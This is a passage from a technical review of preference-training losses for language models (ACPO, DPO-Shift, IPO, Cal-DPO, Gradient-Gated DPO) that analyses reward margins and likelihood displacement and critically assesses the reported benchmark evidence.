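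By the paper's formula, these rewards are log-ratios of about +20 and −250 nats. The preferred response therefore ended far more likely than under the reference model, though it had lost part of an earlier gain. The paper describes a worse outcome, in which the probabilities of both responses collapse.

The average scaled margin, which is the margin in reward units, was 27. At that margin, the logistic loss gives a pair's gradient about four trillionths of its initial weight. The typical pair was therefore contributing almost nothing to the updates, and the decline in the preferred reward probably came from a minority of pairs with much smaller margins. Identifying those pairs would require the distribution of margins.

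ACPO multiplies the rejected reward by a factor that shrinks once the margin passes a target of 0.1 reward units per token, counting both responses. Suppose a batch has average rewards of +10 for preferred responses and −20 for rejected ones, a margin of 30. If its pairs have 200 tokens in total, the target is 20 and the factor is 0.5, which halves the push on the rejected response relative to the preferred one. At 400 tokens the target is 40, which is above the margin, so the factor stays at its upper limit of 0.95 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's.

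With this change, the preferred reward levelled off near +10 and the rejected one near −20, giving a margin of about 30, only slightly larger than DPO's. Huang and colleagues also ran DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected reward by a fixed 0.95. It reached almost the same margin as DPO, but its preferred reward rose about half as much as ACPO's. The three methods would have looked similar to someone watching only the margin.

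IPO's rewards hardly moved. In its usual form at β = 0.1, IPO has a target of 5 nats, or 0.5 reward units, so one would expect nearly flat curves. They are little evidence of how IPO would do with a larger target.

On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. This fits the idea that keeping the preferred response likely reduces invented objects. But Huang and colleagues designed ACPO themselves, and their preference data are private, so nobody else can repeat the exact run. They resampled the benchmark results and report that the gain over DPO is statistically significant, but resampling doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs. In a separate comparison, Gemini judged which answers were closer to the dataset's preferred responses,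 which favours any method that keeps those responses likely.

### Gradient-Gated DPO and three failures in a small model

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) tracked three failures in the language model Pythia-410M. The first, absolute drift, is a fall in the probabilities of both responses. The second is the squeezing effect described earlier, and the third is valley collapse, in which text that was already unlikely loses the most probability.

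After five epochs of DPO on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses had fallen by 11.90 nats and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely output had risen by 5.85.

The proposed remedy multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 as the rejected response becomes unlikely. One version computes the gate from the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when that mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.02 when it is 0.02. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and with the default settings its gate never falls below 0.44.

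The gate directly weakens the push on an unlikely rejected response. It also shrinks the margin inside the loss, so the push on the preferred response takes longer to fade. The table gives the changes from the starting model, in nats.

| Loss | Margin | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
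| Gated DPO, mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

DPO has by far the largest margin and the lowest preferred log-ratio. IPO and the first gated version have exactly the same margin, but the preferred response became less likely under IPO and more likely under the gated version. Cal-DPO, which gives each response its own target, did nearly as well as the gate on the preferred response. A drop in the last column isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the unrelated texts include shuffled words, and a model that assigns those a lower likelihood may have improved.

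IPO's average margin of 8.48 is odd, because the paper's formula gives a target of 5 nats at β = 0.1. The difference suggests that the code used a different scale from the formula. A plot of margins against the target can reveal this kind of error.

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the comparison with four models and two datasets. Under DPO, the preferred log-ratio on Anthropic's dataset fell by 6.24 nats for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. With the gate, the preferred log-ratio rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Model size therefore doesn't predict how severe displacement will be, and results from a 410-million-parameter model can't replace measurements from the run being checked.

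The evidence on answer quality is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts, choosing the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons, but the standard error with 30 prompts is about 9 percentage points. The figures also don't fit the procedure, since two rounds of 30 choices without ties can give 51.7% or 53.3% but not 52.0%. Both the gated and ungated small models often got stuck in repetition. When asked to describe the sea, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times, and the judge still chose its answer.

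Mouiche and Bahi tested their own method, and the results for their DPO baseline vary between experiments. DPO lowers the preferred log-ratio by 11.90 nats in the main comparison but by only 4.84 in an appendix, with the same model and training budget. The gated version raises it by 1.17 nats in one and 3.50 in the other. The gated version clearly beats DPO both times, but its lead of about 2 nats over IPO is smaller than the difference between the two DPO results.
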